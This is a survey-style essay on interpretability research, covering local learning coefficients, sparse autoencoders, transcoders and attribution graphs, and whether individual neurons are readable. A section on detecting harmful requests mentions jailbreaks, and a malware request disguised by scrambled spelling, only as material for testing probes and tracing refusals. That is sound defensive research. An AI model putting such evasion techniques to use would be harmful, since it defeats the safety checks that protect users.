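Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by how much room there is around a solution. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ above the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, and leaving out a logarithmic factor that sometimes appears,

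$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. For the bowl-shaped loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, $\lambda$ is 1, so halving the tolerance halves the volume. For $w_1^2 w_2^4$, which is flat along both axes, $\lambda$ is 1/4, so halving the tolerance leaves 84% of the volume. A low LLC therefore means the weights can vary in many ways with little effect on the loss, and researchers read it as a sign of a simpler solution.

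In the earlier network with two weights whose product should be 4, the loss rises only when the weights leave the curve of perfect solutions, so $\lambda$ is 1/2 everywhere on it. The LLC is therefore the same at the balanced solution $(2, 2)$ as at $(4, 1)$, although minibatch noise affects the two differently. In ResNet-18 image classifiers, Lau and colleagues found that smaller batches and higher learning rates lowered the estimated LLC and improved test accuracy. This suggests that noise did more in these classifiers than rebalance the weights.

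Nobody can compute the volume directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues instead start at the trained weights $w^*$ and take a random walk. Each step follows a minibatch gradient, adds random noise and pulls the weights back towards $w^*$. With $n$ training examples, the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\log n}\left(\text{average loss on the walk} - \text{loss at } w^*\right).$$

If $n$ is a million and the walk raises the loss by 0.001 on average, the estimate is about 72. Flat directions contribute almost nothing, because moving along them does not raise the loss.

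The estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) depends on the settings of the random walk used to compute it. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) reports that a badly chosen step size can let the walk fall into a different solution with lower loss. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) used step sizes from 0.003 down to 0.00001, tuned for each experiment. Singular learning theory defines the LLC only at a minimum, but researchers who study how models develop apply the estimator throughout training.

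### Stages in the training of language models

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the local learning coefficient (LLC) of a small language model with two attention layers, no MLP blocks and about 3 million weights. They divided training into stages at the points where the LLC levelled off, then looked for changes in the model's internal structure and predictions.

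| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common longer phrases and began to use token positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed |
| After 17,000 | No major change identified |

At each position, a previous-token head records the preceding token. An induction head uses that record to find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier in a text, the model is then more likely to predict "Lovelace" after the next "Ada". Training with other random seeds produced a similar division of roles between heads.

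The LLC fell during the third stage, so the model seems to have become simpler while acquiring a new circuit. The saddle-to-saddle picture does not predict this, because each step in it adds complexity. Hoogland and colleagues regard the decrease as unexplained. A year later, *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) still gave no explanation for the fifth stage.

Several later studies used larger models. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) throughout the training of Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Models with a higher LLC were generally harder to compress. When they compressed the models by storing each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was linear over much of training. Nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer, so compressibility is a useful check on the estimates,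 but it doesn't identify any circuits.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) measured how parts of Pythia-14M respond to small changes in the data and found specialised responses to hundreds of patterns. Half of the resulting clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a larger Pythia model, and the clusters stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. The early stages of training may also occur in the same order across models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found that predictions first follow the overall frequency of words and later the frequency of five-word sequences. This result concerns only the models' outputs, and different circuits could produce the same outputs.

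Barez and colleagues point out that researchers have so far matched changes in the local learning coefficient (LLC) to known events only after training. Nobody has used it to predict a transition. Nanda's measures have the same limitation.

### Circuits under construction

A circuit is hard to define while training is still changing it. Halfway through Nanda's second phase, the network contained part of a memorised solution and part of the circular algorithm, and its outputs mixed the two. The restricted loss can separate them because it uses five frequencies identified in the finished network. Without the finished network, a researcher would have had little reason to single out those frequencies. The same problem arises in Hoogland's model, where the heads of the future induction circuit began to connect during the second stage, before the model's outputs or attention patterns had measurably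 changed, so there was not yet any behaviour for the circuit to explain.

An early structure can also disappear. Zhong and colleagues saw a Pizza-like pattern early in the training of a network that ended up as a Clock. Other structures remain visible after they stop being very useful. Pizza networks form extra circles early, which help with pairs that are nearly opposite each other. These circles were still clear in the finished network's embedding, although the main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy. Zhong and colleagues suspect that weight decay had phased the extra circles out of the computation.

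Some networks lose a solution after finding it. In *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning*, Ma (2026) trained small transformers to report, at every position in a string of bits, whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. In one setting, Ma collected 269 runs that had solved at least 80% of the test strings but fell below 50% by epoch 150. Many later recovered. A convolutional network trained on the same task stayed accurate, so the architecture matters. Ma trained the transformers with AdamW on minibatches of 128, and the experiment does not separate the optimiser's effect from that of minibatch noise. Ma compared the networks' outputs rather than their circuits, but a network that has stopped giving the right answers must have changed how it computes them.

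## Rewriting activations with sparse dictionaries

Nanda and colleagues could test their account of modular addition because they had worked out which five frequencies mattered. Nobody has such a list for a language model, which may use millions of features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network, produces a candidate list automatically. Researchers train it to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a direction in activation space. If a layer holds many features in superposition and only a few are active on any input, the entries might match those features.

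### From an activation to a few entries

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. From the activation vector $x$, the encoder computes a number $f_i$ for every dictionary entry. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction $d_i$ by its number and adds up the results:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs to minimise the average of

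$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|.$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second is a sparsity penalty that pushes most of the numbers to zero. The penalty includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise lower it by shrinking the numbers and lengthening the directions. Training uses no labels that specify which concepts to find.

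Take a layer with two neurons and a dictionary with three entries of length 1: $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. There are two simple ways to write the activation $(3, 4)$ exactly:

$$3\,(1,0) + 4\,(0,1) \qquad \text{or} \qquad 5\,(0.6,0.8).$$

The penalty is $7\lambda$ for the first and $5\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the single entry. Two neurons are active, but the SAE represents their activity with one direction that spans both.

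The penalty also shrinks the active values. With only the third entry active, the loss is $(5 - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = 5 - \lambda/2$, slightly less than the correct value of 5. A TopK SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest values, where $k$ is fixed. If the encoder's weights are the three directions, the activation $(3, 4)$ gives the values 3, 4 and 5. With $k = 1$, the SAE keeps the 5 and reconstructs $(3, 4)$ exactly.

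All of this assumes that the network uses the same short list of features that the SAE finds. If the network instead had two separate features with values 3 and 4, the activation would still be $(3, 4)$, and the SAE would still output the single entry. Dictionary entries therefore need not be the features that the network uses, although many papers call them "features".

### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

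In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (October 2023) applied an SAE to a one-layer transformer. They rewrote the activations of its 512 neurons using more than 4,000 dictionary entries, some of which responded specifically to DNA sequences or Arabic script. It was unclear whether the method would work on a model that people actually used.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained sparse dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on any token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One entry responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the dictionary's training data contained only text. Others responded to sarcasm, deception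 or errors in code. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into an entry for deception, because a model can represent lies even if it doesn't lie.

Larger dictionaries had a higher proportion of "dead" entries, which never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of entries were dead in the smallest dictionary and 65% in the largest, which still had about 12 million live entries.

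The early evidence that entries are easier to understand than neurons was thin. In Bricken's study, one author rated a sample of 162 entries and neurons. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger comparison on two image classifiers, with 481 people and 16,835 responses. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a dictionary direction, along with nine contrasting images, and chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. They chose correctly more often for dictionary directions, and the advantage was larger in deeper layers.

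Colin and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation rather than SAEs. Like an SAE, it rewrites activations as weighted sums of directions, but it allows no negative numbers in either the weights or the directions. The experiments therefore support dictionaries in general more than SAEs in particular. The researchers measured whether people could recognise a common visual pattern, which is a weaker standard than predicting what the network does with it.

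### Labels, and what happens when someone changes an entry

Nobody can label millions of entries by hand, so researchers use language models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses one version of a test for these labels. One model sees up to 15 of the texts that activate an entry most and writes a short description. A second model uses the description to guess which of 100 new texts activate the entry, half of which do. The score is the share of correct guesses.

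Averaging such scores across a dictionary's entries can mislead. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe an extreme case in which almost every entry detects one specific pair of words, while a small group of unreadable entries does all the reconstruction. The dictionary's average score would be excellent, so they recommend weighting each entry's score by how often the entry is active.

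A label describes what activates an entry. To find out what the entry does, researchers change its value and run the rest of the model. Setting entry $i$ to a new value $v$ means adding $(v - f_i)\,d_i$ to the activation. Researchers call this ablation when $v = 0$ and steering when $v$ is large or negative. Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet in ways that matched the entries' labels.

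Two entries with nearly the same label can have different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives the example of a model that has to name the colour of grass in one word. Two entries for "green" were active. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other left it unchanged. The second entry feeds into later entries for numerical colour codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing that entry changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

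They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking entries, in which only one entry per group changed the model's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the entries in each group. On their scale, 0 means that the right entry always came first, and random ordering would average 0.5.

| Information about each entry | Average rank of the right entry |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
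| Those texts and the tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its connections to later entries | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The activating texts, which are the usual basis for labels, were barely better than guessing. Adding the connections helped, but the best result is still far from 0. Ten groups is a small sample, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

### Tracing a computation with transcoders

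An SAE describes the activations at one place in the network, but the nonlinearity in an MLP block prevents it from explaining how the block transforms them. A transcoder replaces the block. It learns to predict the block's output from its input using only a few dictionary entries at a time, so each entry represents a small part of the computation.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, whose entries read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

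$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted output of the MLP block. JumpReLU keeps a number if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero.

Substituting these predictions for the outputs of all the MLP blocks gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues compared such replacements with an original 18-layer model on prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Their largest replacement, with 10 million entries, chose the same token only half the time.

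To study a single prompt, researchers therefore add the missing part of each MLP output back in as a fixed "error node". They also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation at their values in the original model. The resulting model exactly reproduces the original output on that prompt, and the direct effect of one entry on another is simple to calculate. If entry $s$ has activation $a_s$ and its connection to entry $t$ has weight $w_{s \to t}$, it contributes $a_s w_{s \to t}$ to the input of $t$. An attribution graph is the network of all these contributions. Researchers prune it to the most influential ones, but it often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

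Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In their introductory example, the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". One path in the graph led from entries for Dallas to entries for Texas, and another led from entries for capitals to a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both paths met at entries that promote the word "Austin". A more direct path from Dallas to Austin ran alongside this two-step computation.

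The graph describes the replacement, so they tested it on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas entries weakened the Texas entries but left those that promote capitals largely unaffected, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas entries and activated California entries found with a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". They had fixed their labels and groups before running these tests, which makes the agreement between the graph and the results more convincing.

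Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model computes.

One reason for the failures is that freezing attention removes it from the explanation. For example, when an induction head completes a repeated name, the graph traces the answer to the name's earlier occurrence but leaves out the head that found it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could explain this behaviour before transcoders existed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later partly fixed this omission by explaining attention weights through interactions between entries and including them in the graph.

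A replacement can also produce the right output by different steps from the original model's. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the local replacement and the original model in the same way, the effects one layer later were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Cross-layer transcoders also merge repeated steps. In a prompt about capitals, transcoders trained on each layer separately showed a chain of seven Copenhagen entries, each activating the next, while the cross-layer version put all of them in the first layer. That graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the computation if the model does build up the signal step by step.

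Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a circuit that other researchers had already worked out. GPT-2 Small can complete a sentence about a war that lasted from 1711 to 17-something with a later year. Goodfire's transcoder matched the model's next token 59% of the time, with 79 entries active on average. It found relevant entries without the laborious experiments of the original analysis, but they were less tidy than the neurons found earlier. One entry mattered only when the starting year was 11. Another promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. Goodfire chose the entries using a single prompt, and averaging over many might have given a cleaner result. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have now re-implemented attribution graphs, with tools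 for open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

### What the dictionary leaves out, splits or swallows

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million entries, had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. These figures are averages, and the error varies widely between prompts. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware disguised by scrambled spelling, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The prompt was unlike most of the transcoder's training data, and safety researchers would often want to study such prompts.

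A dictionary can split the part of an activation that it explains into entries that are too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no entry that was active on all of them. Each candidate covered only some of the prompts, and entries became more specific as the dictionary grew, which researchers call feature splitting. They work around it by grouping related entries by hand, which is laborious and can lose information.

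In a related problem, feature absorption, a general entry fails to activate in some of the cases it should cover. For example, an entry for US cities might not activate for New York and Los Angeles because those have entries of their own. The two-neuron example shows why. Let the direction $(1, 0)$ stand for "US city" and $(0, 1)$ for whatever is specific to New York. A mention of New York then has the activation $(3, 4)$, and using the combined entry $(0.6, 0.8)$ gives a sparsity penalty of $5\lambda$ instead of $7\lambda$. The general entry stays at zero even though the network has represented New York as a US city. The SAE's objective causes this error, but a researcher who looked only at the dictionary could attribute it to the network.

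Matryoshka SAEs, which arrange dictionary entries in levels from general to specific, are one attempt to fix absorption, and Smith and colleagues consider them substantial progress.

### A good reconstruction with the wrong features

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied when an SAE can recover the true features, using a simplified SAE that has no biases or sparsity penalty and shares weights between its encoder and decoder. They proved that if the overlapping features are arranged in opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in Elhage's toy models, the SAE minimises its error when its entries have the same directions as the true features, although the values it computes for those entries can still be wrong.

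One of their examples has three features in two dimensions. The first has a dimension to itself, while the other two share the second dimension with opposite signs. If the features have the values $(0.5, 1.0, 0.8)$, the activation is $(0.5,\ 1.0 - 0.8) = (0.5, 0.2)$. The SAE reports

$$(0.5,\ 0.2,\ 0),$$

which reconstructs the activation perfectly. Yet the strongest feature has shrunk to a fifth of its value, and the third has vanished. Cui and colleagues proved that full recovery is guaranteed in the limit of extreme sparsity, when almost every input has at most one active feature. For less sparse features, they propose giving less weight in the loss to activation dimensions that mix more features, and this made the entries more interpretable in their experiments.

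An SAE can explain much of the variance in activations without learning the directions that generated them. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known feature directions, with 20 features active on average. They gave each SAE 3,200 dictionary entries, one for each feature, and the correct level of sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. One of these, BatchTopK, which keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, matched 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, ordinary TopK, found 99.9% of them.

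In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others, including Matryoshka, recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them common. A rare feature contributes little to the average error, so learning it reduces that error only slightly. The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike concepts in real text.

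TopK's success shows that the activations contained enough information to find the directions. It also goes beyond what the theory guarantees, since 20 features are far from extreme sparsity. But the theory covers the values a dictionary assigns to features as well as their directions, and a dictionary with perfect directions can still misidentify which features are active.

### Dictionaries with random parts

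Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used a different control. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, but kept some parts of each SAE at or near their random starting values. If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has learned the model's features, these SAEs should score much worse than fully trained ones.

The mildest handicap let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. With about 160 active entries, this version explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a normal SAE. It scored 0.88 on a test of automatic labels, compared with 0.90 for the normal SAE. It did as well or better at causal editing, in which researchers transfer some entries from one city to another. For example, they try to change which country the model places Paris in without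 changing the language it assigns to the city.

The directions in this version are only partly random, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to something it has learned. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. So the result does not mean that random directions are as good as learned ones.

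Completely frozen directions, a stricter control, did worse on two of the tests. They explained 58% of the variance and scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on causal editing, where normal SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74. But they matched the normal SAE's score of 0.70 when a classifier had to detect a concept from the single most relevant entry. With 73,728 entries to choose from, some will track almost any simple concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues say their work criticizes the tests and is not a verdict on SAEs. Clearly beating these controls would be better evidence for a new type of SAE.

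They designed the mild handicap after noticing that an ordinary SAE's loss levels off early, while its directions are still close to their random starting values. This may help explain why SAEs trained on the same data learn different entries, as Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025. An SAE is itself a network trained from random weights, and its objective scores only its output and sparsity. Many dictionaries can reconstruct the activations about equally well, so the SAE has its own version of the problem it is meant to solve.

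An even more basic control is to apply an SAE to an untrained language model. Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that SAEs can produce interpretable entries for transformers with random weights. Even an untrained network gives the word "Paris" a consistent vector, so an entry can pick up patterns in the text without reflecting anything the network has learned. A sensible label is therefore weak evidence about training. The swap from Texas to California is stronger evidence, because an untrained model has no knowledge of state capitals for the swap to redirect.

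### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues took a more practical approach, reasoning that if SAEs find the concepts a model uses, SAEs should be useful for some task people already care about. They chose detecting harmful requests, including those disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They compared a probe restricted to a few dictionary entries with an ordinary linear probe on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, and expected the restricted probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

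The ordinary probe generalized better instead, with an AUROC above 0.999 on new jailbreaks and new sources of prompts. (AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one.) Single entries did not fit even the training prompts well. Probes on about 20 entries worked on familiar kinds of prompts but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

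The reconstruction had lost some of the information. When the team trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations, its AUROC on unfamiliar prompts was 0.039 to 0.048 lower than that of a probe trained on the original activations. On familiar prompts, the loss was less than 0.003, so a test limited to those prompts would hardly have revealed it. Partly because of these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

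The interpretability researcher Sam Marks disputed what the experiment had tested, arguing that even a perfect dictionary might not beat an ordinary probe, because a classifier that uses only a few understandable concepts does not necessarily generalise better. Smith and colleagues had raised a similar doubt, since "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of concepts that the model uses. Another reader suggested that the model might represent harm slightly differently from people. A dictionary that captured the model's version would reproduce human labels less accurately but might better predict when the model will refuse, so predicting refusals would be a fairer test.

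These objections weaken the result as evidence about whether the entries are real, but they don't make SAEs more useful for the task. Marks sees more promise in cases where people use their understanding of the entries. In earlier work, he and his colleagues removed a gender bias from a profession classifier by switching off entries related to gender, without data labelled by gender. He later acknowledged that deleting gendered words also worked well. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) list this and other early successes, and note that each came from a study of a single example and that the comparisons with simpler methods varied in rigour.

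The DeepMind team did find one practical use for SAEs, which is spotting flaws in a dataset. While looking for entries that separated harmful from harmless prompts, they noticed one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. They corrected this and other formatting differences before running the comparison, so the ordinary probe's near-perfect score is partly due to the SAE. But they doubt that an SAE was necessary, because Kantamneni's group found similar flaws by reading the texts that most activated an ordinary probe.

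## Whether individual neurons can be read directly

Researchers built sparse dictionaries largely because individual neurons seemed unreadable. In 2023, Bricken's group rated neurons in its one-layer transformer out of a maximum of 14. The median score was 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron. The same year, OpenAI had GPT-4 describe GPT-2's neurons and found roughly 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

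A low score doesn't show why a neuron is hard to read. The neuron may mix unrelated things, or the rater may have missed what its inputs have in common. Nick Cammarata started the OpenAI study and later joined Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that early networks looked tangled because of flawed architectures and weak tools, and that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models. He presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in it. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI had discussed acquiring the company or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

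### The cat neuron and the car circuit

InceptionV1's best-known polysemantic neuron responds to cat faces and car fronts. Olah's group, which included Cammarata, had ruled out a shared visual trait, but Cammarata now traces both responses to a V shape that cats and cars have in common, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of an article in MIT Technology Review.

We could check this with the method Olah's group used on curve detectors. If the neuron responds to the V, a plain drawing of one should activate it, and a cat's face with the V edited out should activate it less. A neuron that responded to V shapes only when fur or metal surrounded them would be harder to classify, because the two patterns it detects would be related but not the same.

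Another example from InceptionV1 introduced the idea of superposition. A car detector's signal appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata took this to mean that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Superposition requires this recovery, since a stored feature has no effect if later neurons don't use it.

Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination. He attributes the connections to ordinary generalisation and composition, and he knows of no other published circuit with the required structure. If he is right, the field can no longer use its original example. The toy models of superposition don't depend on that example, but they show only that sharing dimensions can lower the loss when features are sparse and outnumber the available dimensions, not how often real networks meet those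 conditions.

### InceptionV1 with a better architecture

In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained a new version with the same size and training data, but with architectural changes that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. By his count, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret.

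For this layer, the evidence suggests that the architecture caused the original mess. Better tools cannot explain all of this improvement, because he also retrained the original architecture and its deep layers were still messy. A shortage of neurons cannot explain the original mess either, because the new version is no larger.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as a single car neuron that covered many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. Elhage's toy models suggest instead that a network with too few dimensions makes unrelated features share them. But the features in those models were mostly independent, so the network had no broader category to represent instead. Real images have nested categories, so a small classifier can stop distinguishing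 two kinds of car and still recognize cars. A language model may be less able to do this, because a coarser version of a fact such as a person's birthday is often useless.

The scoring is the weak point because it relies on judgements of what counts as easy to interpret. Other studies of image classifiers have found neurons less interpretable than other directions in activation space. In the large comparison described in the previous section, people recognised the common pattern more often for dictionary directions than for neurons, especially in deeper layers. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reports that neurons in AlexNet give a less complete and less understandable explanation of the network than the principal components of its activations do. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so it may have architectural problems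 of its own, but that would need testing.

### How a neuron takes on neighbouring concepts

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to a pattern he calls recursive generalization. A neuron first responds to one input, then to related ones, and each of these can lead to more. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", later also responded to "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", where those letters are never adjacent. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might consider "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated, although each step between them makes sense.

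In the chance collisions Lecomte describes, random starting weights can lead one neuron to represent both dogs and airplanes, and knowing about the dogs doesn't help a researcher predict the airplanes. When a neuron has instead spread to new concepts in small steps, each concept helps predict the next. Cammarata tracked the least interpretable neurons he could find while retraining the original InceptionV1, and saw them expand into related concepts.

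Gradient descent could plausibly cause such growth even without minibatch noise. If a neuron already makes the right words more likely after "diy", it needs only new incoming weights to do the same after "do it yourself", whereas an unused neuron would have to learn its outgoing weights as well.

With enough steps, one can connect almost any two concepts in hindsight. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, and they want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives. One alternative here would be a set of fake neurons, each made by combining the functions of two real neurons picked at random. If people could link the functions of the fake neurons just as convincingly, a convincing link would be weak evidence. The order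 of events during training is better evidence, because one can check whether "diy" appears between the other two.

Recursive generalization also leaves part of the practical problem unsolved, because each weight leading out of the neuron still applies to all of the neuron's functions at once. This does no harm for "diy" and "do it yourself", which need much the same continuation, but other strings containing "iy" probably need a different one.

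### Counting the jobs of each pole

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. A ReLU neuron is never negative, but many recent language models use gated neurons, whose activation is a product:

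$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here $x$ is the input to the MLP block, and $g$ and $u$ are two lists of weights. The first factor acts as a gate. If $g \cdot x = 3$, the gate's value is 2.86, so $u \cdot x = 2$ gives an activation of 5.7 and $u \cdot x = -2$ gives $-5.7$. If $g \cdot x = -3$, the gate is nearly closed, and the same two values of $u \cdot x$ give activations of only about $\pm 0.3$. The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is its fixed output vector. A positive activation therefore adds a multiple of $w$ and a negative one subtracts it, and quite different inputs can produce positive and negative activations.

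The estimate therefore doesn't mean that 90% of neurons have a single meaning. If a neuron's two poles were independent, they would each have one main meaning in 81% of neurons, and even those neurons could have two meanings, one for each sign.

The result also depends on how weak an activation must be before the audit excludes it. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around Trump, and one for the Titanic that responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. In his experience, including weak activations usually adds related jobs like these. When he looked only at strong activations in some small samples, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures. Errors can also lower the score. Several "unrelated" jobs of the Titanic neuron were actually places where the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding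 text.

An auditor also has to decide what counts as one job, for example whether closely related idioms in two languages are one or two. Cammarata thinks little depends on such choices and treats the 90% as a rough indication. That is reasonable for his main claim, that unrelated concepts seldom share a neuron. But another auditor could get a noticeably different percentage from the same neurons, so the jump from 1.7% in 2023 to 90% in 2026 does not measure how much networks or tools have improved.

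### How many neurons a prediction needs

Even perfect labels would be of limited use if every prediction depended on a large part of the network. Before Cammarata's essay appeared, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), at the non-profit lab Transluce and at Stanford, examined whether this is the case in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B match a verb to its subject, for example by preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents".

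They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this preference and kept the top ones as a circuit. They then set every other neuron to its average activation and measured faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the strength of the preference for the right verb, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit working normally, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron set to its average. If $m$ is 4 for $M$, 3.65 for $C$ and 0.5 for $\varnothing$, the circuit's faithfulness is $(3.65 - 0.5)/(4 - 0.5) = 0.9$. They also checked that disabling only the circuit does about as much damage as disabling everything.

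About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, about the same as the number of dictionary entries needed with SAEs. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons measured the MLP block's output after its second matrix, where the values are coordinates of the residual stream, which has no built-in axes. The circuits were about 100 times smaller when measured before the second matrix, where the nonlinearity gives each neuron its own axis. A more accurate way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the rest of the gap between neurons and SAEs.

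Arora and colleagues also repeated the experiment in which a model works out the capital of a given city's state. They found small sets of neurons that map the city to its state, and changed the model's answer by steering those neurons. Lindsey's group had used a transcoder for this, with error nodes to account for what it missed. Analyzing neurons directly requires no error nodes, because neurons are part of the model itself.

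A circuit of 200 neurons explains one choice between two verb forms in sentences built from simple templates, but it doesn't show what else those neurons do. The next question is how many neurons a model needs for ordinary text.

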